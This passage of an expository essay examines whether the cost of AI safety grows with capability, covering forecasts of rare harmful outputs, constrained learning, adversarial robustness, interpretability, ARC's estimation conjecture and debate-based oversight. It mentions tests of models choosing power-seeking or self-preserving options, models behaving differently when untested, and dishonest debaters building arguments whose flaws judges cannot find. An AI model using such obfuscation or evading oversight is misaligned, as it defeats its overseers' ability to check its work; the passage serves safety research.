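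In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast whether models would reveal information about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used two of Anthropic's models from 2024 and the base versions of both. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how likely the most effective request out of 10,000 to 90,000 would be to elicit the information. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 per cent of the time, which is worse for safety because underestimates give developers false confidence. Jones and colleagues' method also forecast fairly well whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions, although these choices may be a poor guide to what the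 model does in less artificial situations.

Small risks can also add up even when no single request is especially dangerous. If each of 1,000 requests has a one in a thousand chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 requests.

If the pattern continued indefinitely, a test of fixed size would be enough for any deployment, and the cost of testing would shrink as a share of the total. This is the most promising way around the rule of three, and it counts against the growth claim. It saves less at small scales, because measuring elicitation probabilities can take many trials. Sampling 100 responses to each of 1,000 requests takes 100,000 responses, as many as a deployment of 100,000 requests would produce. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided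 this by calculating the model's probability of giving one particular harmful response, which takes a single pass but misses other wordings of the same information.

The forecasts also rely on assumptions that a clean test cannot confirm. One is that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, but attackers change their requests when they learn what works. Another is that the shape of the whole tail can be inferred from the ten highest scores. If a model misbehaves only under a condition that one request in a million satisfies, a test of 1,000 requests will probably contain no sign of it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most about three powers of ten, and a forecast from a thousand requests to a billion covers six. In the invented example, the worst request has a forecast 45 per cent chance of success, but the chance would be 9 per cent if each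 tenfold increase in requests multiplied the exponent by 0.8 instead of two-thirds.

Developers therefore get an estimate rather than a bound. The estimate could help them decide where to look for failures or when to pause a deployment, but a guarantee would also need a justified limit on the forecast's error.

### Learning under a constraint

A system that learns by trial and error can need more experience if it has to satisfy a safety requirement exactly. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) proved how much more experience is needed in a standard model of decision-making, the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the system is in one of S states and chooses one of A actions, which earns a reward between 0 and 1 and leads to a new state with unknown probability. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In a constrained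 MDP, each action also earns a safety score between 0 and 1, and the policy's expected total safety score must be at least b.

For example, a delivery robot might earn rewards for delivering parcels and safety points for staying away from people. Later rewards count for less: each step into the future multiplies their value by a discount factor γ, which is slightly below 1. The weights add up to

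H = 1/(1 − γ)

H, the horizon, is roughly the number of steps the robot plans ahead. It is also the highest possible total of either score. When γ is 0.99, H is 100.

The difficulty depends on the *slack* ζ, which is the safety score of the safest possible policy minus the required score b. If the safest policy scores 70 and the requirement is 60, the slack is 10. The learner can try any action in any state of a simulator, and it has to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best that the constraint permits. It may fail to do so with probability at most δ. Apart from constants and minor logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is

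SA·H³·log(1/δ)/ε² if the safety score may fall short by up to ε

SA·H⁵·log(1/δ)/(ε²ζ²) if the safety score may not fall short at all

The first number is the same as for an MDP with no constraint, so a constraint with a small tolerance requires almost no extra samples. Requiring the constraint to hold exactly multiplies the number of samples by about (H/ζ)². Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

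The extra factor arises because the learner has only estimates of the safety score, so it has to aim above b by a margin Δ. It can raise its score by Δ by following the safest policy on a fraction Δ/ζ of its runs, but each of those runs could lose up to H in reward. To keep the average loss below ε, it can use a margin of at most εζ/H. It therefore has to estimate safety scores to within εζ/H, whereas accuracy of about ε is enough if small violations are acceptable. Since halving an estimate's error takes four times as many samples, an estimate H/ζ times as accurate takes (H/ζ)² times as many.

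| Horizon H | Slack ζ | Slack as a share of the maximum score | Extra factor for zero violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100 |

If the slack stays at 10 per cent of the maximum score as systems plan further ahead, the factor stays at 100, which supports only the level claim. If the slack stays at 1 point, the number of samples needed grows as H³ without a guarantee and as H⁵ with one, so the exponent a is 5/3, which supports the growth claim.

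The growth can be even faster if the requirement covers a whole mission. Suppose the robot may cause at most two accidents on average, and the safest policy causes one every 100 steps. The slack is 1.9 for a horizon of 10 steps and 1 for a horizon of 100, so the factor rises from 28 to 10,000. At a horizon of 200 the slack is zero, and beyond that no policy is safe enough. Setting the limit per step would avoid this problem, but it would allow more accidents on longer missions.

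Later work finds the same dependence on slack in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) covers learners that have no simulator and must explore step by step, and gives the same powers of H and ζ for both versions of the problem. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers problems where later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and the number of samples sufficient for zero violation again grows as 1/ζ².

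These results are about problems small enough to list every state. "Zero violation" refers to an average over many runs, so a policy can satisfy the constraint exactly and still cause a terrible accident on a particular run. The results do show that the tolerance for violations can matter more than the safety requirement itself. A developer who can accept a small shortfall, or choose a requirement with plenty of slack, avoids most of the extra work.

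### Why resisting the worst input takes more data

Random trials give little evidence of how a system will perform against an opponent who looks for the one input that makes it fail. Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to notice. A classifier is *robust* on a picture if no change up to a set size makes it give the wrong label.

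Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can require many more examples than ordinary accuracy. In their first model, each example consists of d numbers, and each number is slightly more likely to be high for one class and low for the other. The noise in each number is much larger than this difference. A learner can nevertheless reach 99 per cent accuracy from a single example, because the d weak clues add up. If an opponent can change every number by up to r, the learner needs roughly

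r²√d

examples, up to a constant. No algorithm can do better than this by more than a factor of about log d.

After a single example, the learner's estimates of which numbers should be high are mostly noise. The errors tend to cancel out on an ordinary new input, but an opponent can make many small changes that all exploit them, so the effects add up. More examples reduce the errors until the opponent's total effect is smaller than the signal.

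For a fixed r, going from pictures of 3,072 numbers to pictures of 150,528 multiplies the examples needed for robustness by seven, while ordinary accuracy still needs only one example. This supports the growth claim if more capable systems take in larger inputs and real data resemble the model. But the result depends heavily on the data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, each number is either +1 or −1. A simple linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust, but rounding each number to the nearer of the two values eliminates this extra requirement by removing the opponent's small changes. Rounding also helped in the aircraft case, where it reduced the problem to a finite list of inputs. In experiments with handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white, rounding greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness.

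Extra examples may also be inexpensive, because they can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) divides a classifier's error into two parts. One depends on whether the label it gives a picture is correct, and the other on whether that label stays the same when the picture changes slightly. Measuring the second part doesn't require the correct label, so a developer can reduce it with unlabelled pictures. With enough of them, training for robustness can take almost as few labelled examples as training for ordinary accuracy.

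*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves, however, that for similar models extra examples can widen the gap in error between robust and standard classifiers, and works out when further data begins to narrow it. This supports the claim that the gap grows, but only over part of the range. Because the trend can reverse, extrapolating from a few small experiments is risky.

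### Why it can take a larger model

Robustness may also require more parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model that must fit n examples, each consisting of d numbers. The model needs about n parameters to fit the examples at all, but about nd to fit them smoothly, so that a small change to the input can't change the output much.

They measure smoothness with the Lipschitz constant L, which is the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. For a model with m parameters that fits the data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, L is at least about

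√(nd/m)

With n parameters, L is at least about √d. With nd parameters, it can be a small constant that doesn't depend on d.

The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that means a smooth function's outputs are nearly all close to their average. Any single smooth function is therefore very unlikely to fit labels that are randomly +1 or −1, and its probability of fitting all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). Up to logarithmic factors, a model with m parameters can represent around e^m meaningfully different functions. For at least one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the data, m must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

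Training a large smooth model and then compressing it into a small one does not avoid this limit. Stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise could avoid it, and Bubeck and Sellke mention experiments in which stopping early improved robustness.

For a given kind of input, the smooth model needs about d times as many parameters, regardless of the number of examples. The theorem therefore supports the level claim, but it supports the growth claim only if d increases with capability. The level claim is also weaker than it looks, because developers already use far more parameters than examples for many tasks. They may have added many of the parameters needed for smoothness for other reasons, and Bubeck and Sellke suggest that these extra parameters may help explain why large models work so well.

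Applying the formula to real pictures requires guessing the effective number of dimensions, which is much lower than the number of pixels because neighbouring pixels are related. For a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust model needs between one million and ten million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy had jumped from 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at around three million. For ImageNet, a set of 14 million photographs, they estimate at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 million to one billion in the robust networks of the time. They call these estimates highly speculative.

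Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption about the distribution and found a limit that no number of parameters can overcome. When examples with noisy labels fill a bounded space densely enough, some with different labels are so close together that any function fitting them all has to be steep. In the worst case, for n examples in d dimensions, L is at least about n^(1/d). If n grows faster than exponentially with d, no smooth fit exists. This would strongly support the growth claim if developers kept adding low-dimensional data and fitting its noise. But the bound weakens as the dimension rises. With a million billion examples, n^(1/d) is 10 for 15 dimensions and only about 1.3 for 150.

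According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), researchers have since extended the law to the error measures commonly used to train classifiers. It still concerns models that fit noisy data very closely. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) mentions a language model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on a trillion word fragments. A model with so many more examples than parameters can hardly fit all the noise, so the law may not apply to it.

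### How far scaling went with image classifiers

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much robustness improves when developers use more compute to train for it. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, on which the best ordinary networks are nearly 100 per cent accurate. Adversarial training, the usual way to make a network robust, takes about nine times as much compute per step as ordinary training because it has to find alterations that mislead the network. It doesn't prove that a network is robust, so the scores only show how well networks resist known attacks.

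They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures, varied the pictures' quality, and fitted formulas to the results. They used the formulas to divide computing better between network size and data, and matched the previous record with 20 per cent less computing in training. Their best network, which took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to train, correctly classified 74 per cent of altered test pictures, compared with the previous record of 71 per cent.

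The formulas also predicted that robust accuracy would plateau at about 90 per cent, even with unlimited computing and perfect data. Getting close to that would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times as many as the study's best network used, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Each step takes nine times as much computing for small and large networks alike, so that is a level result. The slow rise in accuracy supports the growth claim, because the robust network needs increasingly more computing than an ordinary one as the accuracy target rises, and no amount of computing gets it past the predicted plateau.

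But part of the plateau comes from the specification. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the pictures that had fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90 per cent. In about a tenth of cases, the alteration had changed the picture so much that the original label was no longer right, so a network that gave the same label as a person would be marked wrong. A better specification would exclude these pictures, which would reduce the remaining gap from 26 percentage points to about 16.

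The forecast also assumes that methods stay the same. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues reported that the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47 per cent. By 2024 it was 74 per cent, though the test used a different set of attacks. The improvement came from better methods, more artificial data and more computing. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that further progress would need better training algorithms and network designs.

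Jones and colleagues cite later studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which language models became harder to manipulate when they used more computing on each response. Some of the extra computing needed for robustness could therefore happen while the model runs, and a developer could use it only for risky requests. To test the growth claim, researchers would have to measure whether more capable models need a larger share of extra computing to resist equally determined attackers.

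## The cost of understanding a trained model

Someone who knows how a system works can predict what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a small language model they had trained on Python code. At the end of a list, the model has to predict one closing bracket, or two if the list is inside another list. They found that it averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, rather than keeping an exact count, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

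This suggested two ways to make the model fail. A stray open bracket in an earlier comment should push the average up, and a very long list should dilute it. Both attacks worked, and the second also worked on ordinary models of similar ability. Random tests would reveal these failures only if they happened to include such text.

Understanding can also replace a huge number of tests. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to predict a network's behaviour from its weights, gives an example in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose a disaster requires three conditions at once, each with a one in a million chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a disaster is 10^(−18). Estimating the three chances separately takes about three million trials, whereas estimating the chance of a disaster directly would take about 10^18. But someone first has to study the system closely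 enough to know that the conditions are independent.

### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise, probably because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate the concepts:

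1. Researchers run text through the model and record the activations x at one layer.
2. An encoder turns x into n scores, one for each candidate concept. There are usually far more candidates than numbers in x.
3. The encoder keeps only the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
4. A decoder multiplies each remaining score by a fixed list of numbers for that concept and adds up the results. The total, x̂, is an approximation of x.
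5. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂.
6. People or programs look at the text that gives a candidate a high score and try to describe what it has in common.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million candidate concepts on GPT-4's activations. To find out how much it missed, they replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's approximation. The altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on an older measure, which compares the approximation with deleting the activations. Deleting them does so much damage that even a poor approximation scores well.

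Developers lose no performance if they keep using the original model and study it with the autoencoder. But the explanation leaves out whatever the autoencoder missed, which could include a dangerous behaviour. To rely only on what the autoencoder captured, they would have to run the altered model. Training that model cost ten times as much as training an equally capable ordinary one, a safety tax of 900 per cent before counting the autoencoder. Even then, they would know only which concepts were active at one layer, not how the other layers produce or use them.

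There is some evidence for the growth claim. Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the autoencoder grew. For GPT-4, the amount of text needed to finish training an autoencoder rose roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of candidates. Since the computing for each piece of text is roughly proportional to n, ten times as many candidates would take about 45 times as much computing. Some error seemed likely to remain at any autoencoder size. But these trends are for one technique with k fixed, and they don't show how the computing needed for an adequate explanation compares with the computing needed to train the model.

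Researchers have since used related methods to trace calculations inside commercial models. According to Gao and colleagues' 2025 paper, the clearest of these results require a separate analysis for each prompt and don't fully explain what determines which earlier words a model uses.

### Models with few connections

Developers can also train a model to be easier to understand. In the bracket experiment, the training program set all but the largest weights to zero after every step. It kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units.

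To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues chose 20 simple Python tasks. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while the model still performed well, replacing each removed unit's activation with its average value. The remaining units and connections form a *circuit* for that task. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the correct quotation mark, single or double, has only nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type.

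These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability, a safety tax of 9,900 to 99,900 per cent, and they still come without a guarantee. Better software could reduce the computation, but Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones.

The evidence on whether this tax grows with scale is mixed. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its performance and its readability. However, the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. More complicated tasks are also harder to trace. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, while the parts involved in counting brackets have about 1,500. A researcher needed about a day to understand each of the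 three circuits the team studied closely, and a capable model would have a vast number of circuits.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This makes the approach more informative but doesn't reduce the compute the models require.

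Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to use a sparse model to study an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to output the other type. They suggest training such sparse models only on narrow but important subjects, like deception. As with Gooen's proposal for risky actions, the saving depends on knowing which part of the system's behaviour matters.

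### From an explanation to a proof

Researchers usually test an explanation of a model by experiment, which doesn't establish how the model behaves on untested inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove minimum accuracy. They trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. This task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all.

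The networks use a simple method. They give each number a weight that rises about 3.4-fold with every increase of one, so the largest number usually dominates, and then they copy the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can use these facts to avoid checking every input. For instance, it can replace each input with simpler ones that contain at most three different numbers, and assume the numbers come in the least favourable order.

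| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking even those | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, but it allows nearly 60 times as many errors as the networks make. That would be a serious weakness in a bound on dangerous failures. Gross and colleagues tried 102 variations and found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network. They also saw signs that shortening a proof lost less accuracy when the explanation behind it was more accurate. Leaving one refinement out of the third proof, for example, halved the accuracy it could prove but did not noticeably reduce the computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using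 such proofs to test explanations that researchers have obtained in other ways.

Understanding the model also makes the required computation grow more slowly. With v possible numbers, k numbers in each input and d activations at each position, the first proof takes computation proportional to v^(k+1)·k·d, and the second takes computation proportional to v³k². Lengthening the inputs from four numbers to ten would multiply the computation by about 170 billion for the first proof and about six for the second. This is the best example so far of how an explanation could avoid the exponential growth that makes exhaustive checking infeasible.

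Some of what happens inside a network looks like noise, and a proof has to allow for all the unexplained parts combining in the worst possible way. Suppose each of 100 parts can move the output up or down by one unit. The worst total is 100, but if the parts are unrelated, a typical total is about 10. With 10,000 parts, the figures are 10,000 and 100. The gap between the worst case and the typical case therefore widens as networks grow, and the proof may guarantee nothing useful. Gross and colleagues regard this as a key obstacle, and it supports the growth claim for proofs unless researchers can explain nearly all of the noise.

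### Estimates that compete with sampling

ARC wants to avoid both the need for people to understand the network and the worst-case assumption that a proof makes about unexplained parts. An algorithm would use ARC's explanations to estimate something like the probability of a catastrophic output, so the explanations could be as large and unreadable as the network. The algorithm would treat unexplained parts as unrelated unless the explanation includes a reason not to.

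A single ReLU shows the difference between such an estimate and random sampling. If its inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. A short calculation gives this value exactly, while averaging 10,000 random trials typically leaves an error of about 0.006.

ARC calls its conjecture the *matching sampling principle*. Let M be an architecture with parameters θ, which takes two strings of bits, a context c and an input x, and outputs a number. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, for which the following hold for every tolerance ε > 0:

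- G takes time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is proportional to the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε²·E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]], where c and x are random. In words, the estimate's average squared error is no greater than that of 1/ε² random samples.
- G is *mechanistic*, which means that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

The context prevents the explanation from simply stating the right answer, because the explanation is too short to list the answers for every possible context. The third condition has no formal definition, so the conjecture is not yet a fully mathematical statement. ARC's working rule is that G must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2^n possible inputs, and the explanation suggests only that the average is zero. Sampling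 would estimate an average of 1, but G would have to output 100/2^n.

An explanation is useful only if somebody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the conjecture, in which an explaining algorithm follows the network's training and builds the explanation as it goes. ARC conjectures that every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. Its estimates must be as accurate as sampling, on average over both random training runs and random contexts. ARC notes that if explaining takes as long as training, the alignment tax is 100 per cent, which it considers "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

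### What ARC has shown so far

Most of ARC's successes are with random problems or with networks that nobody has trained yet.

| Problem | Estimates from structure compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| Random logical formulas, and some random problems in geometry and algebra | At least as good |
| Random networks with 2 hidden layers of 256 units | About 1,000 times better |
| Random networks with 4 such layers | About 10 to 100 times better |
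| Random networks with 8 such layers | Worse in the most detailed version |
| Trained network with 10 parameters | Much better |
| Trained network with 32 parameters | About equal |
| Trained network with 432 parameters | No adequate estimate |

The results for random networks come from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The paper's method starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs, then calculates the averages and correlations of each layer's units from those of the layer before, without running the network on any inputs. More detailed versions also track how three or four units vary together.

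They proved that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and n units in each, the method can reach a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the advantage grows with the network's width. The proof requires ε to be small and covers only certain types of unit, although in experiments the method also worked on others, including ReLUs. The method works less well on deeper networks, and nobody yet knows how to match sampling on very deep random ones. The comparisons also count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and the current software often runs slower than sampling, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges.

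The gains were greatest for rare events. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30 per cent, using about as much computing as 5,695 random trials, which would almost certainly not include an event that rare. If the same were possible for trained models, developers could train a model to avoid a disaster that had never happened in training or testing.

However, the method depends on the weights being random, because it ignores the patterns across many units that training creates. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks released in January 2026, shows how quickly the problem gets harder. Its 10-parameter network identifies the smaller of two numbers. Researchers deduced from its weights that it should fail about once in 13,000 attempts, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of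 samples.

The 432-parameter network is trained to find the second-largest of ten numbers. Researchers worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far, but most of the others have too many connections to analyse this way. Small errors in the explanation also added up. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a "major research breakthrough", and GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many parameters.

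ARC is also working on networks in which only the last layer has been trained, and has made partial progress. It has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. But Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, says the group does not yet fully understand how to find structure and use it in an estimate in any non-trivial case. He says continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

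### What the conjecture would mean for the growth claim

If the second version of the conjecture is true, developers can use computing power to understand a network after all. Explaining the network would take at most a constant multiple of the computing needed to train it, so the exponent a would be no greater than 1. That multiple might be large, but it would not keep rising with scale. This would match the linear overhead that Christiano found plausible in 2017, though not the sublinear overhead he hoped for. Making an estimate would take as much computing as running the model on a certain number of inputs. If that number stays fixed, the computing needed for an estimate shrinks relative to that needed for training as models grow, because developers usually train larger models on more data.

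A method that only matched sampling would still need a lot of compute to rule out rare failures, because sampling needs billions of trials to rule out a one-in-a-billion risk. ARC expects to do much better on trained networks because they have so much structure to exploit, but the conjecture doesn't guarantee this. If the conjecture is true, the same amount of compute as sampling would give an estimate that doesn't rely on the model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it.

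The result would be weaker than a proof but could still be a guarantee. A squared error can exceed 100 times its average in at most 1 per cent of cases, so over random training runs and contexts, an estimate could be off by more than ten times its typical error at most 1 per cent of the time.

Such a guarantee would require access to the model's training. Cryptographers generally believe that it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless, which is one reason ARC plans to watch the training. An inspector could not certify a finished model if the company had kept no suitable record of its training. The estimate also requires a description of the inputs the model will receive and a program that recognises catastrophic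 outputs. If the model could produce catastrophic outputs that this program failed to recognise, the estimate would understate the risk.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, ARC's executive director, calls the conjecture's second version a bet about scaling laws. The bet is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. People have usually managed to explain by hand the mathematical patterns they found by hand, so he hopes that gradient descent can produce explanations of what it finds. This history is only moderately encouraging, because it shows that people tend to find explanations eventually, but not that explaining a pattern takes about as much work as finding it. Christiano puts the chance that the bet is right below 50 per cent, and the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent.

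He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. The most direct evidence against the growth claim would be a method that matched sampling on the 432-parameter network, and then on trained networks ten and a hundred times larger, without needing a larger multiple of the training compute at each step up in size.

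## The cost of supervising systems more capable than the supervisor

A lawyer who reads 200 words a minute needs more than eight hours to read a 100,000-word contract. A developer with ten times the computing power can have a model draft ten times as many contracts, but the lawyer reads no faster. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so reviewers can't skim them. Having experts read every such document a model produces in training would be far too expensive.

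Reviewers may also read all of a model's work and still miss a mistake. If the work becomes harder to follow and the share of failures they notice falls from 90 per cent to 9 per cent, they need ten times as many trials with no detected failures to support the same bound on the failure rate. If the share is zero or unknown, no number of such trials can support a bound.

*Scalable oversight* is the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Most proposals use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, so that people do only a small part of the checking.

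### Checking and producing

These proposals rely on the hope that checking an answer is easier than producing it, as it is in Go. No human player can tell the program AlphaZero which move to make, but anyone who knows the rules can work out who won, and that was enough to train it to a superhuman level through games against itself.

Software is hard to check completely. Tests show how a program behaves only on the cases tested, and the remaining bugs are hard to find by reading the code. No single observation can prove that a program is correct, though one bug is enough to prove that it isn't. A formal proof of correctness would be easy to check, but most software doesn't come with one.

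Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared how well models solve programming problems and logic puzzles with how well they judge answers to them. Models that solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems could tell right answers from wrong ones 76 to 91 per cent of the time. A model that accepted every answer would be right about 60 to 74 per cent of the time, so the advantage is smaller than it looks.

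### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method of oversight in which two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a less capable judge decides which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. A second model claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The dispute narrows to one call to a software library, and then to which version of the library the company uses. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

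Complexity theory gives a measure of how much debate could help. A judge working alone can answer the questions that a fast algorithm can answer. A judge who is shown a proposed solution can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check. With a debate of many rounds, the same judge can in principle answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer using a limited amount of memory, however long it took. This class includes problems like counting the primes below a 100-digit number, where each number is easy to test but there are too many to go through.

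Suppose a calculation has a billion steps. One debater states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. The other picks the half it claims contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half. After 30 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly. In a calculation with 2^100 steps, no real debater could work out what the memory contains halfway through, so an honest debater could lose to a dishonest one.

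### What doubly-efficient debate proves

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues found protocols in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing, even if its opponent has an unlimited amount. In the simplest, a proposer writes out every step of its work, a challenger points to a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the work has T steps and the longest question for a person has length l, the requirements are as follows, leaving out constant multiples:

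- The honest debater's computing grows as T log T.
- The judge's time grows as l log T.
- The number of human judgements does not grow with T at all.

A person would therefore judge the same number of sentences whether a contract had ten pages or ten thousand. The debater's computing grows only slightly faster than the work itself. When the work grows from a million steps to a billion, the computing grows about 1,500-fold, an exponent a of about 1.06. If supervision required nothing more, the growth claim would be technically true but hardly matter.

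Human judgements vary, however, so the protocol needs more resources. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether caffeine helps students learn, and tells it to leave out any study with clear methodological flaws. The proposer estimates that 75 per cent of people would call a particular study flawed. If the challenger disputes the estimate, human raters judge the study, and the proposer wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75 per cent.

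Small errors in these estimates can add up over a long piece of work. Let K measure how sensitive the final answer is, so that shifting the probability of each human judgement by up to one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by less than K points. The number of human judgements grows as K², and the protocol saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T. A constant number of judgements can still be large. Even when K is 1, the published protocol uses about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one challenge, although proofs often use much larger constants than practice requires.

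Debate needs people only during training. When the model is in use, the debate still takes place, and users trust the answer unless the challenger objects. The challenger therefore adds to the running cost of every answer, which supports the level claim. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for similar protocols that use a single model and no opponent. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that for a problem of size n, the judge has to inspect only about log n bits of the debate.

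The largest hidden overhead comes from T, the length of an argument that a person could check in full, because the model may have reached its answer in far fewer steps. If a model recognises a promising drug after a thousand steps because it has seen many similar molecules, but an argument that people can follow takes a million steps, the safe method needs at least a thousand times as much computing. In the software example, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Whether the tax grows depends on whether these arguments lengthen faster than the models' own work, which the theorem doesn't settle.

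### Obfuscated arguments

Debaters could avoid writing everything out if they could go straight to the flaw, as in the dispute over the software library. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments with human debaters and judges in which this failed. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could find the error.

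Factoring is a simple example. Suppose the question is whether a number has any factors, and the number is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that it does, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. A dishonest debater says there are none, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which.

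Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factoring is so hard. But they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they saw no general way to distinguish those arguments from honest ones that were long and complicated.

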